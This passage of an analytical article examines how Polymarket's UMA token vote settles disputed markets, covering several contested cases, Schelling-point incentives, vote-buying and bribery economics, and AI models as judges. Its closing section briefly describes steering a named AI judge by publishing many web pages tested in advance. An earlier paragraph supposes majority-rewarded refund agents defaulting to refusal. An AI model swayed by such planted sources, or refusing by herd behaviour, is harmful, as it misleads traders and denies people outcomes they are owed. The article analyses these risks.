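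### Four later disputes

Traders have fought over much larger sums since Venezuela, and for different reasons:

| Market | Amount traded | What was in dispute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will Zelensky wear a suit? (July 2025) | Over $237 million | A word | No |
| Will Ukraine agree to a mineral deal? (March 2025) | About $7 million | Very little | Yes |
| Will Strategy sell any bitcoin by 31 May? (June 2026) | Over $60 million | The deadline for evidence | No |
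| Will the US and Iran agree to a permanent peace deal by 15 June? (June 2026) | Over $120 million | A word | Over 99% of votes for Yes on 17 June, with voting still open |

Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, had worn military-style clothes in public since Russia's invasion in 2022. In June 2025 he went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket and matching trousers. Photographs clearly showed what he wore, so the disagreement was over whether it counted as a suit. The rules relied on a consensus of credible reporting, and many news outlets had called it a suit, but the voters settled on "No". That could be defended on the grounds that the reports fell short of a consensus, but many voters seem to have judged the outfit for themselves. If a rule makes the press the authority on what a word means, a voter's own definition shouldn't matter.

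The mineral-deal market failed even though the outside sources hardly conflicted. Traders bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a deal with President Trump before April 2025. Trump had said that one was close, but the two governments signed nothing until 30 April. The market still settled as "Yes" in March. According to press reports at the time, one holder cast about 5 million tokens from three accounts, around a quarter of the votes. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its users' expectations but refused refunds because it didn't consider this a market failure.

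In the Strategy case, both sides accepted the same facts. Strategy, a company that holds a large amount of bitcoin, disclosed on 1 June 2026 that it had sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May. The Defiant reported that the sale was worth about $2.5 million and was the company's first since 2022. The two sides disagreed about whether a sale before the deadline counts if nobody could know about it until the next day. "Sells any Bitcoin by May 31" seems to refer to the sale itself, so "Yes" looks like the better answer on the question's wording. Settling on what is known at the deadline avoids a wait for filings that might take months, but a market that does this should say so in its rules before anyone bets.

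The dispute over the Iran market was about the word "permanent". The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026) quotes the rules, which required an agreement that hostilities had ended or would "permanently cease", or some other clear sign of a "lasting end to hostilities". On 15 June the two governments announced a memorandum that the Trump administration presented as the end of the conflict. It included a 60-day ceasefire and left Iran's nuclear programme and the sanctions for later talks. Two days later, Trump said that if he didn't like it, "we'll go back to shooting at them". A single source thus supported both answers. If voters had applied the standard from the Strategy case, they would have had to disregard this remark because it came after the deadline.

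Reports also differ on how much money was involved. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) gives a figure nearly three times The Block's, which covers only the contract with the 15 June deadline. The larger figure probably includes contracts with other deadlines.

### Why voters who are paid to agree might tell the truth

UMA rewards voters for agreeing with one another, because it has no independent record of the right answer. In 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling gave the reason this might work. He asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if they couldn't communicate, and many chose Grand Central Station at noon. People who want to match each other's answers look for the one that stands out. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, applied the idea to oracles in 2014. He argued that if strangers must all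 give the same answer without talking, the truth is the answer most likely to stand out, so each should report it.

Suppose a voter gains g for matching the majority, loses s for voting against it, and thinks the majority will choose "Yes" with probability q. Voting "Yes" has an expected value of qg − (1 − q)s, and voting "No" has an expected value of (1 − q)g − qs. "Yes" is better whenever q is above one half, whatever g and s are.

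The truth affects that calculation only through q. A voter who is certain that Strategy sold bitcoin in May, but expects most others to vote "No", earns more by voting "No". The scheme therefore works only if there is one clear answer that all voters expect the others to see. Questions about football scores usually have such an answer, but the question about Zelensky's jacket didn't.

When the truth doesn't stand out, voters will look for something else that does. They can read the public debate on Discord to see which way the large holders lean. They can also look at the market's price, but this is circular, because the price is traders' forecast of the vote. After Strategy had disclosed its sale, "Yes" still cost only 12 cents, because traders were predicting how the voters would decide, not whether the sale had happened. A voter who followed that price would have helped to make the prediction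 come true.

Near-unanimous votes are also weaker evidence than they look. More than 99 percent of the votes on the Iran deal were for "Yes", but if every voter expected the others to choose "Yes", the share would be about the same whether or not the deal was permanent. The problem is the same as with Goldman's guru and his followers, except that these voters are paid.

Designers of AI systems can create the same problem by accident. If a shop ran five agents on every refund request and rewarded each one for matching the majority, the agents would learn to predict one another. This would be harmless on easy requests, but on hard ones they might all default to whichever answer was easiest to predict, such as refusing the refund.

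### Who holds the tokens

The argument also holds only if there are many voters, none large enough to affect the result. Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, reports a *Wall Street Journal* analysis of blockchain data which found that the ten largest accounts held more than half the voting power in most disputes. In the Iran dispute, nine holders were enough, according to Dina. A holder with a quarter of the votes doesn't have to guess what will stand out to other voters, because they will be guessing how that holder will vote.

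The *Journal* linked at least 60 percent of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts, and in roughly one dispute in five, at least one voter had money on the outcome. Those figures don't show that bets changed any result, because a voter with a bet may have little voting power or may have bet on the right answer. But the penalty for voting with the minority is too small to deter a voter with a large bet from voting for the outcome that pays.

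Suppose a holder has staked tokens worth $50,000, the penalty is 0.1 percent of the stake, and the holder's contracts will pay $20,000 if the market settles as "Yes". Voting "Yes" against the expected majority costs $50. That is worth doing if the vote has more than a 1 in 400 chance of tipping the result, which someone with several percent of the tokens could easily believe.

One prominent voter, known as Scout, admitted to regularly voting on contracts in which he held positions, and a group of UMA voters removed him over allegations of manipulation. He told the *Journal* that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". He is partly right, because a holder with $500 of tokens and no bet has little reason to spend an evening reading a memorandum about Iran, while a trader with $20,000 at stake has probably read every word. But the trader has also already settled on the interpretation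 that favors his bet.

### What it costs to buy a vote

The last condition is that corrupting the vote must cost more than it earns. Rock'n'Block argues that UMA meets this condition because a majority of tokens would be too expensive to buy. Whether that's true depends on how you count the cost.

Suppose 20 million tokens normally take part in a vote and each is worth $1. An attacker who buys from existing voters needs just over 10 million tokens, because each purchase also removes an honest vote. That costs about $10 million, ignoring the rise in price that the purchases would cause. The attacker also buys 5 million "Yes" contracts at 10 cents each on something that hasn't happened. If the vote makes them pay out, the profit on the contracts is $4.5 million.

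The attack can make money on these figures, even though it seems to lose money, because the attacker still owns the tokens afterwards and can sell them. If the scandal has cut their price by 30 percent, the attacker loses $3 million on them but makes $1.5 million overall. The fall in the tokens' value protects the vote only if it exceeds the attacker's other gains, which in this example would require the price to fall by more than 45 percent.

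How far the token price falls also depends on whether anyone can tell that an attack took place. If the attacker falsifies a football score, everybody will know, and the tokens may become almost worthless. But half of the public may agree with the result if the attacker tips a dispute over the word "permanent", and the price might fall by only 5 percent, which would cost the attacker $500,000.

An attacker also needs to buy fewer votes when the question is ambiguous. If honest voters split 95 to 5, an attacker must control about 47 percent of all votes to reverse the result. If they split 60 to 40, a sixth is enough, since that sixth plus 40 percent of the other five sixths is half. A holder with a quarter of the votes, as in the mineral-deal market, could reverse any result if at least a third of the other votes were already on the holder's side.

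An attacker can use the same tokens to vote in every dispute open at the time, and so collect from several markets with one purchase. But the possible profit is smaller than the trading volumes reported in the news suggest, because a contract that changes hands ten times counts ten times towards volume but pays out only once. The attacker must also find people willing to sell many contracts at a low price, and heavy buying would push the price up and attract attention.

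Buterin described a cheaper attack in 2015, in which the attacker doesn't buy any tokens. Suppose each voter earns $10 for matching the majority and nothing otherwise, and the true answer is "No". The attacker publicly promises $11 to anyone who votes "Yes" and ends up in the minority, and locks up enough money in a smart contract to make the promise believable.

| | Most others vote "No" | Most others vote "Yes" |
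|---|---|---|
| **Vote "No"** | $10 | $0 |
| **Vote "Yes"** | $11 (from the attacker) | $10 |

Voting "Yes" now pays better whatever the others do. If every voter chooses the higher payout, "Yes" wins, nobody ends up in the minority, and the attacker pays nothing. A secret ballot doesn't prevent this, because voters reveal their answers at the end and can then claim the bribe. In practice some voters would refuse out of honesty, or because a successful bribe would ruin the value of their tokens. The attacker also risks a large bill if many voters take the bribe but "Yes" still loses. Even so, a rule that pays people to agree lets an attacker bribe them to agree on a false answer, and the attacker may never have to pay the bribe.

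### What Polymarket and UMA have answered

Polymarket's main reply is that disputes are rare. Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage* quotes a spokeswoman who said 0.2 percent of contracts reach a UMA vote and praised the system for distributing authority over results. Chepkova reports that more than 1,150 markets had gone to arbitration by mid-May 2026, already more than in all of 2025. If both figures count the same thing, Polymarket had about 575,000 contracts in that period.

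Most of those must have been easy to settle. A series of five-minute bets on one coin's price produces 288 contracts a day, none of which needs debate. A low overall rate is therefore weak evidence about contracts on wars and elections. *Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful* makes the related point that markets settle cleanly mostly where people already agree on what happened. A trusted answer is most valuable on controversial questions, where ambiguity is also most likely.

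One commenter on that post replied that traders can allow for the risk, as they do with any business partner who might not pay. That is a fair point about traders' profits, especially for someone who spreads money over thousands of contracts, but it is less reassuring for anyone who uses the prices as forecasts. An agent that read the 12-cent price as a 12 percent chance that Strategy had sold bitcoin would have been badly wrong, because the company had already announced the sale.

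Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, has conceded that the process is "messy" and promised improvements. Polymarket can already resolve some ambiguities by adding a note, called a clarification, to a market's rules after trading has begun. Clarifications are not allowed to change the question's basic intent, and UMA's voters are supposed to take them into account. They can settle an ambiguity in minutes, but by then traders have bet on different readings, so whoever writes the note decides who wins. It would be safer to write clarifications before events make one reading more profitable.

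In rare cases, Polymarket has also stepped in after a vote. According to PolymarketGuide's *Polymarket and UMA*, it may refund the losing side if a result contradicts the meaning it intended for the market. The blockchain keeps UMA's answer, while Polymarket's website may show another. An agent that checks the blockchain and one that checks the website could then report opposite results for the same contract. The right answer depends on whether the user wants to know what the smart contract paid or what Polymarket now considers the outcome.

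UMA's changes, including the approved proposers and the longer reviews, have all moved power away from anonymous voters, and another such change may follow. OpenZeppelin (2026) audited UMA code for a council that would hear disputes before the token holders do. The council could decide a question or pass it on, and if it did nothing for long enough, anyone could send the question to a vote. Its decisions would be final. Critics complained that the list of proposers was a step towards centralisation, and they would have a stronger case against the council. But ten accounts already hold most of the votes, and a council would at least have to answer for its decisions if its members were known.

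### An exchange that decides, and a market that splits

Kalshi, Polymarket's main rival, settles disputes itself. It is an exchange registered with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of such contracts, so traders who object to a decision can complain to the regulator about the company. But because Kalshi alone decides, its mistake or its interest in the outcome can determine how a market settles.

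Chepkova explains that Polymarket chose UMA partly because leaving disputes to outsiders helped it argue that it was a decentralised offshore system beyond the CFTC's reach. That argument has become much weaker since Polymarket bought a licensed US exchange and returned to the American market in late 2025. The investor Nic Carter thinks Polymarket should take responsibility for resolving disputes itself.

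Kalshi tries to avoid disputes by drafting its contracts carefully. Devor (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying they contain provisions for "all possible event scenarios". No contract can do that, but one can come much closer than rules that call one source "primary" and say others "also suffice". Domer, a trader who has used prediction markets since 2007, told Devor that neither company has got the process right and that both need to be more open about it.

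Augur, an older blockchain market, has a more drastic remedy for a dispute that keeps growing. It splits into parallel versions, one for each answer, and token holders must move their tokens into one of them. Traders can then choose which version to use. If they abandon the version that accepted a false answer, its tokens become nearly worthless.

This raises the cost of an attack. In the earlier example, the attacker would lose almost all of the $10 million spent on tokens, instead of $3 million, for the same profit of $4.5 million. But a split disrupts every market on the system, so it can only be a last resort. It also works only if outsiders can recognise the truthful version. If the system had split over Zelensky's jacket, traders would probably have divided between the two versions, and neither set of tokens would have collapsed.

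### AI models as judges

A language model might seem a better judge than token holders, who may have bets on the outcome, or exchanges, which may have interests of their own. In early 2026, the political scientist Andrew Hall proposed that a market's creator choose a specific model and write its exact prompt when the market opens, then record both on the blockchain so that nobody can change them. Risk Labs had already begun testing a bot in 2025 that suggests outcomes for Polymarket's questions.

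A fixed model has advantages over a vote by token holders. It has no bet on the outcome, and an attacker can't control it by buying half the tokens. Traders can also test the prompt on imaginary events before they bet, which they can't do with token holders.

An AI judge's accuracy is easy to overstate. If only 0.2 percent of contracts reach a vote, a judge that got all of those wrong and everything else right would still score 99.8 percent. A useful test would contain only disputed contracts, but then someone has to supply the right answers. If the test uses UMA's results, it will mark a model right for saying that Zelensky's outfit wasn't a suit and wrong for saying, correctly, that Ukraine hadn't signed a mineral deal. The score would then measure how well the model predicts UMA's voters. Independent experts could grade the cases instead, and where they disagreed, the right conclusion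 would be that the rule didn't settle the case.

Models also tend to overlook conflicts between documents and believe repeated claims, which matters here. A trader with a million dollars at stake can afford to publish many web pages, and can test them on the named model beforehand to see which ones change its answer. Fixing the model in advance prevents anyone from choosing one that favors their side, but it also lets an attacker prepare for that specific model. A list of permitted sources would help, provided the rule also covers what happens when they disagree.

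Using a single model would also expose thousands of markets to the same errors. If the model tended to read "by 31 May" as "publicly known by 31 May", that tendency could affect every contract with a deadline. Using several models from different companies would reduce this risk, though they may have learned similar tendencies from similar text.

Models may be more useful before a market opens than after it closes. The creator of the Venezuelan contract could have asked several models to apply the draft rule to an invented outcome, such as the electoral authority declaring one winner while most newspapers report another. If the models gave different answers, or the same answer for incompatible reasons, the creator could have rewritten the rule before anyone had bet.
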